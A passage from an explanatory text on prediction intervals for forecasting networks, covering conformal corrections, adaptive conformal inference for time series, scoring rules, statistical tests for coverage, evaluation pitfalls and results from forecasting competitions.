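5. For a new input x, issue the interval from L(x) − Q to U(x) + Q.

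An outcome's score is its distance to the nearer bound of the interval, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside. For the electricity operator's interval of 29.4 to 34.2 GW, a peak of 35.2 GW has a score of 1.0 and a peak of 33.2 GW has a score of −1.0.

With 99 calibration examples and 90% nominal coverage, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.6 GW, the operator's interval becomes 28.8 to 34.8 GW. If the network's original intervals are too wide, the 90th smallest score is negative. A score of −0.3 GW, for example, narrows the interval to 29.7 to 33.9 GW.

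#### The guarantee and its proof

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The network learned from other examples, so it treats these 100 cases alike, and their scores are exchangeable too. If we break ties at random, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new outcome lies inside the corrected interval whenever its score is at most Q, the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores. This happens if the new score has rank 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

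For any n, the same argument gives

1 − α ≤ P(the new outcome falls inside its interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit requires that there are no ties. The argument uses nothing about the network, its loss or the error distribution.

The calibration set must also be large enough for Q to exist. It needs at least 9 examples for 90% nominal coverage, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. With fewer examples, k is larger than n and the interval is infinite.

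The coverage guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so coverage with any one calibration set can be higher or lower. For continuous scores and 90% nominal coverage, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration examples and 1 point with 1,000.

#### Tests on 11 datasets

Romano and colleagues compared ten methods at 90% nominal coverage on 11 datasets, with 20 random splits of each. These are six of them, with widths relative to the average size of the outcomes:

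| Method | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Network for the mean, conformal interval of constant width | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Network for the mean, conformal interval scaled by predicted error | 90.0% | 1.81 |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |

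The corrected quantile network gave narrower intervals than the uncorrected one and had higher coverage, despite training on half as many examples. Romano and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the correction can narrow intervals that cover too much. The other is that cross-validation could choose the quantile levels for the corrected models, while the uncorrected ones had to use 0.05 and 0.95. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the correction.

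The scaled intervals in the second row use a second network to predict the size of the first network's errors. The second network has to learn from errors on the training set, which are too small if the first network has overfitted. Quantile networks do not need a second network.

Because one Q moves both bounds, the misses can still all lie on one side. A variant computes separate scores, L − y and y − U, and corrects each bound by the 1 − α/2 quantile of its own scores. With 99 calibration examples and 90% coverage, that quantile is the 95th smallest score on each side. Each bound has its own guarantee, which suits an operator who is mainly worried about high peaks. In the tests, this variant increased the mean width of the network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58.

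### A network with three outputs

Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, developed a similar correction at about the same time. Their network outputs a lower bound L, a median M and an upper bound U, and is trained to minimise the sum of the pinball losses at levels α/2, ½ and 1 − α/2. Cumulative steps like those described earlier keep the outputs in order.

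The score here is a ratio:

c = max( (M − y)/(M − L), (y − M)/(U − M) ).

The score is the factor by which the interval from L to U must stretch around its median M to reach the outcome. The method takes the k-th smallest score, ĉ, with k as before, and gives the interval from M − ĉ(M − L) to M + ĉ(U − M). The same proof by ranks applies.

The operator's interval has a median of 31.0 GW, so a peak of 35.2 GW gives c = 4.2/3.2 = 1.31. If 1.31 were the k-th smallest score, the corrected interval would be 28.9 to 35.2 GW. On an easy day with an interval of 30.5 to 31.5 GW around the same median, the same factor adds only about 0.16 GW to each side. Conformalized quantile regression with Q = 1.0 GW would add 1.0 GW to each side and triple the width. Stretching works better when the network has learned which days are hard, but it magnifies the mistake when the network's relative widths are wrong.

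Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the additive correction typically gave tighter intervals in finite samples. They also proved that both methods are efficient in large samples under additional assumptions.

Kivaranovic and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 100 inputs and noise that grew with some of them. The uncorrected quantile network's intervals covered too few outcomes throughout the input range. Conformal intervals of constant width covered too many where the noise was small and too few where it was large. The corrected network's coverage was close to 90% over most of the range. On bike rentals and road traffic, relabelling a network with normal outputs also gave accurate coverage, but in many runs its intervals were two or three times as wide as those of the three-output network.

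#### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

A forecaster with one calibration set may want a guarantee for that set instead of an average over all possible ones. Kivaranovic and colleagues provide this with a second procedure. It trains K networks at different nominal coverages, such as 90%, 91%, …, 99%, and selects one whose intervals contain at least 90% of the calibration outcomes. Then

P(true coverage ≤ 1 − α − ε) ≤ K e^(−2ε²n).

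With ten networks, about 6,600 calibration examples are enough for 95% confidence that the true coverage is above 88%. The bound is conservative, since the measured coverage of a single network has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points with that many examples. Lam and Zhang's selection rule, described earlier, instead requires coverage to exceed the nominal level by a margin.

### Coverage at a single input

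These guarantees don't ensure the intended coverage for each kind of input. The forecaster in the earlier example had intervals that covered 86.3% of outcomes on hard days and 93.7% on easy ones. Overall coverage was already 90%, so with a large calibration set Q is close to zero and the correction barely changes the intervals.

A better correction cannot fully solve this. A guarantee for every input and every distribution would require intervals of infinite expected length wherever single inputs have probability zero. Around any such input x, there is a region so small that the data almost certainly contain no case from it. If the distribution changed so that every outcome in that region equalled 1,000 GW, the data would almost certainly look the same, and the method would issue the same interval at x. But the guarantee also holds for the changed distribution, so the interval must contain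 1,000 GW with probability about 0.9. The same is true of any other value, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

Barber and colleagues show that a modified conformal method can still give a weaker guarantee of coverage within a limited class of groups, such as sets of similar patients. How wide the intervals must be depends on how complex the class is. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists newer compromises, including a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

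If the groups do not overlap and the forecaster picks them in advance, the simplest solution is to compute a separate Q for each. The proof by ranks then holds within each group. For the forecaster above, the correction would move each bound outward by 0.16 on hard days and inward by 0.09 on easy days, which restores 90% coverage on both. But each group needs enough calibration examples of its own, so the groups cannot be very small.

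### Why time series break the guarantee

Time series are rarely exchangeable. Calibration errors come from the past, so they may not represent future errors if conditions change. If a forecaster calibrates 90% intervals in months when the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, then uses them in months when the standard deviation is 2, they will cover only 59% of outcomes. Even without such a change, large errors tend to follow one another, so the rank of the next score depends on the scores just before it.

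#### Adjusting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The method replaces the fixed α in the correction with a value α_t that changes after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. At each time, the method corrects the network's bounds with the quantile of past scores at level 1 − α_t. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α_t by 0.001. As with the pinball gradient at level 0.9, the steps cancel when there are nine hits for every miss.

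The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T outcomes,

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ (αT − number of misses).

The left side cannot grow without limit. If α_t falls below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Dividing by γT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

whatever the data do. For a year of hourly forecasts with γ = 0.01, the share of misses is within about one percentage point of 10%.

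*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the stream of data. Alternating between infinite and empty intervals in the right proportion would also satisfy it. A larger step size γ tightens the bound but makes the interval widths less stable.

#### Ensembles and recent errors

In *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022) use the whole history for both training and calibration. They split it into consecutive blocks, three in their tests, and train a quantile network on each. For each past hour, they average the forecasts of the networks that did not train on its block and compute separate scores for the two bounds. For new hours, they average the forecasts of all the networks and correct each bound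 with a quantile of its scores. After every 24 forecasts, they replace the oldest 24 scores with the newest.

Instead of exchangeability, the method assumes that the errors keep the same distribution over time and that errors far apart in time are nearly independent. Under these assumptions, coverage is only approximately correct.

The table shows results for recurrent networks with 90% nominal coverage. The constant-width method, EnbPI, applies the same idea to point forecasts. Each cell gives coverage and then mean width as a fraction of the range of outcomes:

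| Series | Quantile network | EnbPI | Corrected quantile ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, mean of five Portuguese customers | 73%, 0.17 | 90%, 0.28 | 90%, 0.24 |
| Solar power | 91%, 0.37 | 91%, 0.63 | 90%, 0.35 |
| Wind power | 89%, 0.71 | 90%, 0.97 | 92%, 0.86 |
| Temperature | 82%, 0.20 | 94%, 0.34 | 94%, 0.27 |

The correction helped most on the Portuguese data, where the uncorrected networks' coverage was far too low. On wind power, it made the intervals 20% wider and raised coverage by two percentage points, although coverage was already nearly high enough. The advantage over constant-width intervals is largest for solar power, because output at night is easy to predict.

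The printed algorithm corrects each bound with the 90% quantile of its scores, which would allow 10% of outcomes to miss on each side. The two-sided guarantee of Romano and colleagues needs the 95% quantile. Since the measured coverage is close to 90%, the software may differ from the printed algorithm.

#### Coverage within a day

Prediction intervals with good long-run coverage can still cover far too few outcomes on some days. Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, show a wind power forecast with 90.2% coverage overall but only 54.7% in some selected 24-hour windows. They tested corrections on nine wind, solar and hydropower series. Uncorrected recurrent quantile networks covered between 43% and 92% of outcomes at 90% nominal coverage, and adaptive conformal inference brought all nine series to between 88% and 91%. The theoretical bound is very loose at their step size of 0.001.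 On the German wind series, with about 5,000 forecasts each, it guarantees only that the share of misses is within 18 percentage points of 10%.

Sanchela and Anand then counted the 24-hour windows in which coverage was at least 90%. Adaptive conformal inference reached that level in 61% of windows. They propose a variant that replaces miss_t in the update with a weighted average of past misses, giving more weight to recent misses and to misses at times when coverage over the preceding 24 hours was poor. The variant raised the share to 72%.

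A window passes only if at least 22 of its 24 outcomes fall inside their intervals. If each interval missed independently with probability 10%, only 56% of windows would pass, so a pass rate of 61% is less worrying than it may seem. Most of the improvement with the new method seems to come from its higher overall coverage, which averaged 92.6%. If misses were independent at the corresponding rate of 7.4%, 74% of windows would pass. On the four German wind series, the new intervals were 11% to 13% wider. For normal errors, raising coverage from 90% to 93% requires intervals 10% wider, so a forecaster could probably get a similar result by setting a higher nominal coverage.

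The new rule responds faster to sudden changes. In a simulation where the noise abruptly became two to three times as large, adaptive conformal inference covered 70% to 72% of the next 180 outcomes, while the new rule covered 86% with intervals 26% to 38% wider. But adaptive conformal inference adjusts very slowly at the step size used, 0.001, so a larger step might have reduced the difference in coverage. Sanchela and Anand have not proved a long-run or local guarantee for their rule.

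#### Choosing a score that fits the forecast

Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, study which score to use in the correction. They combine several kinds of network with several scores and find the interval by searching numerically for the values of y at which the score equals Q. They can therefore use scores with no simple formula for the bounds, such as the distance from y to the nearest values in a set of forecast samples. After each outcome, they add its score to a sliding window and drop the oldest one.

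The comparison uses a version of the interval score that penalises misses more heavily when coverage falls clearly below 90%. On one solar power series, a recurrent network with 99 quantiles scored 0.36 with constant-width intervals. Measuring misses relative to the width of the network's own interval lowered this to 0.23, and the nearest-value score lowered it to 0.22. On the solar and wind collections as a whole, quantile networks did better than ensembles when the correction adapted to the input.

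The ranking changed in a test with unfamiliar data. Schweizer and colleagues trained and calibrated networks on the same noiseless sine wave, then added two new frequencies in the test period. They turned off the sliding window, so the correction could not adjust to the change. No score gave the quantile network adequate coverage. Because its training data contained no noise, it learned quantiles that were close together, and they stayed close when the wave changed. A network that kept dropout on while forecasting did better because its repeated forecasts varied more on the new wave, which led the adaptive scores to widen the intervals there.

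## How to compare a forecaster with benchmarks

A conformal correction can give any model correct average coverage when the data are exchangeable, so correct average coverage does not show that a network is worth using. Testing whether the network improves on simpler methods requires benchmarks, a score, a way to tell a real difference in scores from luck, and test data that the network could not have learned from.

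### What each benchmark tests

A useful network should beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. With a weekly season, the electricity operator's forecast for next Tuesday is this Tuesday's peak. The interval comes from past differences between peaks a week apart. If 5% of them were below −1.9 GW and 5% were above 2.1 GW, a peak of 31.0 GW this Tuesday gives a 90% interval of 29.1 to 33.1 GW for next Tuesday.

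Climatology uses the distribution of past outcomes for the same time of year and ignores recent values. Comparing a network with it shows whether the network gains anything from its inputs. Climatology can also be harder to beat than the seasonal naive forecast. If values a season apart are unrelated, their difference has twice the variance of the values. For normal outcomes, seasonal naive intervals are then 41% wider than climatological ones, and the climatological forecast scores 29% better. A network that beats the seasonal naive forecast by 29% on such a series may therefore have learned nothing from its inputs.

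Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from a weighted average of its past values, with the most weight on recent ones. ARIMA models predict a series from its own past values and past forecast errors, often after taking differences between successive values. Their standard intervals assume normal errors and usually widen with the horizon. For a random walk whose hourly steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 GW, the 90% interval is ±0.8 GW one hour ahead and ±1.6 GW four hours ahead. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) review the field in *Forecasting*. They consider both methods still valuable and note that simple approaches such as exponential smoothing are less prone to overfitting than complex ones. Comparing a network with these benchmarks shows whether it gains anything from nonlinear patterns, extra inputs or other series.

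Daily financial returns are hard to predict, but large movements tend to follow one another. A GARCH model forecasts their variance from the last return r and the last variance:

σ²_t = ω + a r²_{t−1} + b σ²_{t−1}.

With ω = 0.05, a = 0.10 and b = 0.85, the long-run variance is 1. If the variance was 1 yesterday and the return was 4%, today's variance is 0.05 + 1.60 + 0.85 = 2.50, so the interval is 58% wider than usual. A network that only reproduced this effect could look impressive against a benchmark with constant width.

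Like the networks, two benchmarks don't assume an error distribution. Quantile regression averaging feeds the point forecasts of several models into a linear quantile regression trained on the pinball loss. If a network can't beat this linear benchmark, its hidden layers aren't improving the forecast. A quantile forest grows many decision trees, weights each training outcome by how often it lands in the same final branch as the new input, and computes quantiles from the weighted outcomes. The forest captures nonlinear patterns with little tuning, but it can't forecast a value outside the range of its training outcomes.

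To measure what a distribution-free loss contributes, the benchmark should be a network with the same architecture that outputs the parameters of a distribution. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) proposed a well-known example, a recurrent network that at each step outputs the parameters, draws a value from the distribution and feeds it back as the next input. The distribution family has to suit the data. On monthly sales of 1,046 car parts, the average quantile loss relative to the strongest earlier method was 1.19 for a network with normal outputs, 0.99 for one with negative binomial outputs, which suit counts, and 0.94 for DeepAR, which also used negative binomial outputs. The networks also handled variation in scale differently, so the family may not explain the whole gap, but beating only the normal network would still have been weak evidence for a new method.

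### What each score rewards

The average pinball loss is in the units of the outcome, so series with large values dominate it. There are two common ways to make it unit-free:

weighted quantile loss = 2 Σ ρ_τ(y, q) / Σ |y|

scaled quantile loss = average of 2 ρ_τ(y, q) / a,

where a is the average absolute difference between past values one season apart in the same series. The weighted loss divides only once, by the total of all outcomes, so large series still dominate. The scaled loss divides each series by its own typical change, so it treats series more equally.

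Suppose a new model raises the pinball loss for a city from 20 to 22 and halves it for a village, from 1 to 0.5. The weighted loss rises by 7%. If a is 100 for the city and 5 for the village, the scaled loss falls by 20%. The first score suits a company that pays for every megawatt of error, and the second suits someone who wants a model that works on many kinds of series. (The formula for the weighted loss that Salinas and colleagues print has the weights for over- and under-prediction swapped, which would reward the 0.1-quantile when τ is 0.9. It looks like a misprint.)

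The CRPS measures accuracy across the whole distribution, but a forecast with poor 95% intervals can still score well, as engression did on the electricity data. The scaled interval score, which is the interval score divided by a, depends only on the interval's two bounds. At 95% coverage, each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of width, so a few large misses can determine the result.

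These scores measure how future steps move together only when applied to totals. Salinas and colleagues scored forecasts of total sales over nine weeks. When they shuffled the samples within each week, every week's quantiles stayed the same, but the links between weeks disappeared and the loss for the 0.9-quantile of the total rose by 10%. Besher and colleagues point out that the energy score, which evaluates whole paths, can also miss errors in how steps depend on each other. As an alternative, they describe the variogram score, which compares forecast and actual differences between pairs of steps.

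### Skill relative to a benchmark

With many series or datasets, a forecaster can divide each model's error by a benchmark's error on the same task and average the ratios. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, use the seasonal naive forecast as the benchmark and combine the ratios by their geometric mean:

skill = 1 − exp( (1/R) Σ log(E_r / B_r) ),

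where E_r and B_r are the errors of the model and the benchmark on task r, and R is the number of tasks. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one task can't decide the result.

The geometric mean makes opposite results cancel. If a model halves the benchmark's error on one task and doubles it on another, the error ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their geometric mean is 1, so the model's skill is zero. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, and it is still 1.25 if the model and the benchmark swap roles, so each would appear 25% worse than the other. With the geometric mean, changing the benchmark never changes the ranking, as long as no ratio reaches a limit.

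The skill score still depends on the benchmark. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same formula but takes the last observed value as its benchmark, which is easier to beat on strongly seasonal series, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. In fev-bench, the Temporal Fusion Transformer described earlier has a skill of 32.2% against the seasonal naive forecast, and an ensemble of classical statistical methods has 20.7%. The network's error is therefore lower than the ensemble's by 1 − 0.678/0.793, or about 15%, which is a better measure of what the network adds.

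A win rate measures how often a model beats the others but not by how much, so it can rank models differently than skill does. In fev-bench, the statistical ensemble has a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 34.4% for CatBoost, a library for boosted decision trees, but CatBoost has the higher skill, 23.0%. Win rates also change whenever someone adds a model to the comparison.

### When coverage and width pick the wrong forecaster

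Many papers report coverage and mean width separately and choose the narrowest intervals among those with sufficient coverage. This example has 90% intervals for 100 outcomes, which range over 100 units:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of every interval | 10 | 12 |
| Outcomes covered | 88 | 91 |
| Distance of each miss from the interval | 1 | 15 |
| Average penalty for misses | 0.12 × 20 × 1 = 2.4 | 0.09 × 20 × 15 = 27 |
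| Interval score | 12.4 | 39 |

A's intervals are narrower than B's, and its misses are so small that they hardly matter, yet a coverage-first rule rejects A and selects B. B would have the better interval score only if its misses averaged less than about 0.2 units. In experiments by Besher and colleagues, two models covered all 12 test months of an airline passenger series but had very poor interval scores because their intervals were far too wide.

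#### Coverage-width criteria

One way to avoid two separate numbers is to combine them. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) is close to the LUBE loss:

CWC = (W / r) · [1 + 1{C < 1 − α} · exp(−η(C − (1 − α)))],

where W is the mean width, r the range of the outcomes and C the empirical coverage. As Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, note, Khosravi and colleagues proposed η = 50. With that value, A scores 0.10 × (1 + e) = 0.37 and B scores 0.12. Lower is better, so the criterion also prefers B, by a factor of three. It can't do otherwise, because the distance of a miss does not appear in the formula.

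The criterion also jumps at the nominal coverage. The factor in brackets is 2.65 when 89 of 100 outcomes fall inside their intervals and 1 when 90 do. Even intervals whose true coverage is exactly 90% cover fewer than 90 outcomes in 42% of such tests. Like the LUBE loss, the criterion is zero for intervals of zero width.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, questioned whether the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) is suitable, and Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) published a reply. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives a case in which the CWC assigns a worse score to a much narrower interval with similar coverage, and proposes a revised criterion. Schweizer and colleagues prefer the interval score.

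Wibbeke and colleagues viewed CWC more favourably, finding it among the most dependable of the 13 metrics they tested. They drew forecasts from normal distributions centred on the true outcomes, distorted them in four ways, and checked whether each metric became at least 3% worse. When they cut every standard deviation by 10%, most proper scores did not become 3% worse.

The threshold explains much of this. For normal errors, such a cut raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3% and the expected score of a 95% interval by 2.2%, although coverage falls from 95% to 92%. In another test, multiplying every predicted mean by 0.9 improved several proper scores. This may have been a real improvement, because when a forecast scatters around the outcome, shrinking it by 10% lowers the expected squared error unless the outcome is more than 4.4 times the standard deviation of the scatter. CWC is therefore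 a sensitive test for intervals that cover too little, but that doesn't make it a good way to choose between forecasters.

#### Shorter intervals that are worse

In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) construct a method that narrows intervals on average without changing coverage, but is useless in practice. In their example, past data show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Another, Bob, picks a quarter of his patients at random, tells them "0 to 0 years", and tells the rest "0 to 5 years". Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients, but Bob's average width is 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice.

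In general, the trick gives an interval of zero width with probability 1 − p and otherwise one with coverage (1 − α)/p. It shortens the average width if the extra coverage requires little extra width. The average never gets shorter with normal errors around a correct forecast, but it can when the point forecast is biased. Min and colleagues added a bias to ten datasets and got shorter intervals on nine, with coverage still at about 90%. On the bike rental data, for example, the width fell from 20.5 to 19.6.

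The interval score penalizes a forecaster that reduces its average width by giving some zero-width intervals at random and widening the rest to maintain coverage. Suppose a biased model's errors are uniformly distributed between 9 and 11 units in size. Symmetric 90% intervals around its predictions are 21.6 units wide and have an expected score of 21.8, where lower is better. Giving zero-width intervals 5% of the time cuts the average width to 20.7 but raises the expected score to 30.8, because those intervals miss by 10 units on average.

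Min and colleagues propose a different check, interval stability, which measures how much the width varies when someone reruns the method on the same input. This check detects Bob's random choices, but the variation is zero for any deterministic method, so a doctor who gave the zero-width interval to every patient whose file number ended in 0 would pass.

Proper scores also require care when a method can issue infinite intervals, as adaptive conformal inference can. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages the interval score over finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. A method could improve this average by giving infinite intervals in the hardest cases, so a fair comparison must include both figures.

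### Could the difference be luck?

If misses are independent, the standard error of empirical coverage is √(α(1 − α)/n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases at 90%. The difference between 88% and 91% in the example is therefore no reason to prefer B. Empirical coverage is even less precise in smaller tests. On the airline series, the best-scoring model covered 11 of 12 months, but intervals with a true coverage of 75% would cover at least 11 in 16% of such tests.

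#### The rate of misses

Kupiec's test compares the observed number of misses, m, with the promised rate α. Its statistic is

2 [ m log( (m/n) / α ) + (n − m) log( (1 − m/n) / (1 − α) ) ].

If the true miss rate equals the nominal rate and misses are independent, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. With 100 cases, 90% intervals pass the test if they have between 5 and 16 misses. Passing is weak evidence of correct coverage, because intervals with a true coverage of 85% fail only about a third of the time.

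#### Misses that cluster

Christoffersen's test checks whether a miss makes another one more likely. Take 200 pairs of consecutive days:

| | Next day a miss | Next day a hit | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a miss | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| After a hit | 12 | 168 | 6.7% |

The overall rate is exactly 10%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. Christoffersen's statistic is twice the sum of one term for each of the four cells. Each term is the cell's count times the logarithm of its share of the row divided by the overall share of the same outcome. Here the statistic is 14.9, well above the same threshold of 3.84. The operator's intervals are more likely to fail just after a failure, so they probably react too slowly to changes in the noise. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test with a threshold of 5.99.

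The clustering test is for one-step forecasts. Week-ahead forecasts made on successive days are affected by mostly the same unexpected events, so their misses cluster even if every forecast is ideal. The test also compares only neighbouring days, so it can fail to detect a pattern such as misses that always fall on Mondays.

#### Differences in scores

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasters by any score. Let d be the difference between their scores in each case, d̄ its average over J cases and σ̂ its estimated standard deviation. Besher and colleagues give the statistic as

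T = √J · d̄ / σ̂,

which is approximately standard normal in large samples if the forecasters are equally good. In the comparison of A and B, d̄ is 26.6. If the two forecasters' misses are unrelated, σ̂ is about 86 and T is 3.1, which is strong evidence for A.

That calculation treats the cases as independent. Suppose B's nine misses occurred in consecutive hours of one storm. If misses generally came in runs of that length, the standard error would be about three times as large and T would fall to about 1. The variance estimate therefore has to include the correlation between nearby score differences, particularly for forecasts several steps ahead.

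The Giacomini–White test checks whether information available at the time of the forecast predicts which forecaster will do better. It might show, for example, that A is better in winter and B in summer, although they tie over the year. With more than two forecasters, some pairs will differ by chance. To account for this, the model confidence set procedure repeatedly removes the worst forecaster until the rest no longer differ significantly.

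In a benchmark of many tasks, the ranking of models may also depend on which tasks were chosen. To check this, Shchur and colleagues resample their 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times and recompute the difference between two models each time. They treat the difference as significant if the middle 95% of the results excludes zero.

### Design faults

A random split of a time series lets a network learn from the hours on both sides of a test hour. Suppose that demand, after removing its usual pattern, follows a first-order autoregressive model with a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive hours. The best one-hour-ahead forecast from past data alone has an error of 0.31 standard deviations. Adding the following hour reduces the error to 0.23, so intervals can be 27% narrower than any real forecaster could achieve.

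Rolling evaluation compares models at successive cutoff dates. At each cutoff, the evaluator gives every model only the data before that date and scores its forecasts for the next H steps. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 cutoffs for datasets with few series and one for the largest. Salinas and colleagues trained their network once and reused it at later cutoffs, which takes less compute than retraining but gives an advantage to benchmarks that refit each time.

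Overlapping horizons make a test look larger than it is. If 300 daily cutoffs each produce a 30-day forecast, there are 9,000 scored outcomes but only 329 different days. With 9,000 independent cases, the standard error of 90% coverage would be 0.3 points. If all the forecasts for a given day hit or miss together, the standard error is at least 1.7 points, even when the days are independent and weighted equally.

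Tuning on the test set is harder to spot. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that choosing the architecture, inputs, thresholds or even regions by test performance inflates the reported skill. If 20 variants are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 2%, the one with the best score will look 3.7% better than it is, on average. Tuning needs its own period, after the training data and before the test data. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning and training windows overlapped in time, but note that this could only have harmed their results, since the test period came later.

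Benchmarks need the same inputs and history as the new method, and a similar tuning effort. A poorly trained competitor can make a comparison misleading, as the failed quality-driven networks in the tube loss comparison show. Dropping the tasks on which a model crashes would also make it look better than it is, so Shchur and colleagues give the model the seasonal naive score on those tasks.

A pretrained model has learned from a large collection of series before a user applies it, so its training data may include the test outcomes. Even if it trained on only the earlier part of a test series, it is no longer forecasting an unfamiliar one. Testing it in a new place doesn't help if it trained on data from the whole world, as the weather forecasting paper points out.

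Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any overlap between their training data and the benchmark, and replace the affected scores with those of an older model that had no overlap. This relies on developers' honesty, because nobody has a reliable way to detect overlap from outside. Hiding the test data or collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist would remove that reliance. But hidden data prevent researchers from seeing where their models fail, and waiting for new outcomes can take months.

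## Results in competitions, energy and economics

In a forecasting competition, entrants submit forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and the organisers score everyone in the same way. Three competitions required quantiles or intervals. Entrants in GEFCom2014, an energy competition, forecast 99 quantiles, and the organisers scored them with the pinball loss. M4 (2018) required 95% intervals and used the scaled interval score. M5 Uncertainty (2020) required nine quantiles of retail sales. All three competitions predate the pretrained forecasting models of recent years.

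### Networks and boosted trees in the competitions

The scaled interval score is a multiple of the sum of two pinball losses, so a network can train directly on the quantity that the M4 organisers measured. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winners of both M4 tracks, for point forecasts and for intervals, relied heavily on deep learning. Slawek Smyl's winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network and required highly customised code. Its success could be due to factors other than the loss, such as the smoothing component and the large number of series it could learn from. Boosted trees were already strong at the time. The M4 runner-up used them, and they had taken several top-ten places in the GEFCom competitions.

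Most of the top entries in both tracks of the M5 competition, including both winners, used boosted trees, usually from the LightGBM library. Neural networks came second and third in the track for point forecasts. In the uncertainty track, described in *The M5 uncertainty competition* by Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021), entrants forecast the distributions of 42,840 series of Walmart unit sales, from single products in single stores up to totals. They gave the median and the bounds of four central intervals for each of the next 28 days. In *A solution for M5 Forecasting*, Chiew and Choong (2022) describe their 13th-place entry in this track, a hybrid of LightGBM and DeepAR, the recurrent network that outputs a distribution's parameters. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes another entry that combined both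 kinds of model.

Januschowski and colleagues, who include developers of DeepAR and of the multi-horizon quantile network described earlier, had expected deep learning to do better. They attribute the result mainly to the tree software's robustness. Multiplying an input by a constant does not change a tree's forecast, whereas a network needs carefully scaled inputs. LightGBM's default settings also work well on most problems. One entrant used LightGBM with hardly any work on the inputs and came 59th in the point-forecast track. None of the top entrants reported changing the library's code, so they could spend their time preparing inputs and tuning and combining models.

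This is evidence more about trees and networks than about losses, since boosted trees can also minimise the pinball loss. But M5 does show how assuming the wrong error distribution can make prediction intervals worse. If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, nothing sells on 61% of days, so the median and all four lower bounds are zero. A normal 95% interval with the correct mean and variance runs from −0.9 to 1.9, so it misses the 9% of days with two or more sales.

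Januschowski and colleagues found that DeepAR's accuracy on the M5 data was far from satisfactory with its default Student-t distribution, which is continuous and symmetric. Switching to the negative binomial distribution greatly improved its accuracy. A convolutional version of the multi-horizon quantile network did well with its defaults, without requiring users to know which distribution fits retail sales.

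A forecaster who knows which distribution to assume can do very well with a parametric model. Minimize Regret's *Approach to Estimate Uncertainty Distributions of Walmart Sales* (2021) describes the entry that came sixth of 909 in the uncertainty track and first for individual products in individual stores. The entry used a state-space model, which tracks a changing sales level over time, with hand-made seasonal factors and a negative binomial distribution for sales.

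### A network that outputs probabilities

Jozef Baruník and Luboš Hanus avoid choosing a distribution in another way. Their network outputs the probabilities that the outcome will be at or below fixed thresholds, which they take from the quantiles of past outcomes. Baruník and Hanus (2024), in *Taming data-driven probability distributions*, train it on cross-entropy, the loss that deep distribution regression applies at each bin boundary. The true probabilities minimise its expected value, whatever the distribution. If F_j is the output for the j-th of p thresholds, they add the penalty

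λ Σ_j max(0, F_j − F_{j+1}).

The penalty is necessary because each threshold has its own output, so the probabilities can fall as the threshold rises. If the outputs for electricity prices of €40, €50 and €60 are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.41, the penalty is 0.04λ. Like the crossing penalty for quantiles, it doesn't guarantee that such outputs won't occur. To get quantiles, Baruník and Hanus draw a smooth increasing curve through the probabilities and read off the price at which it reaches each quantile level.

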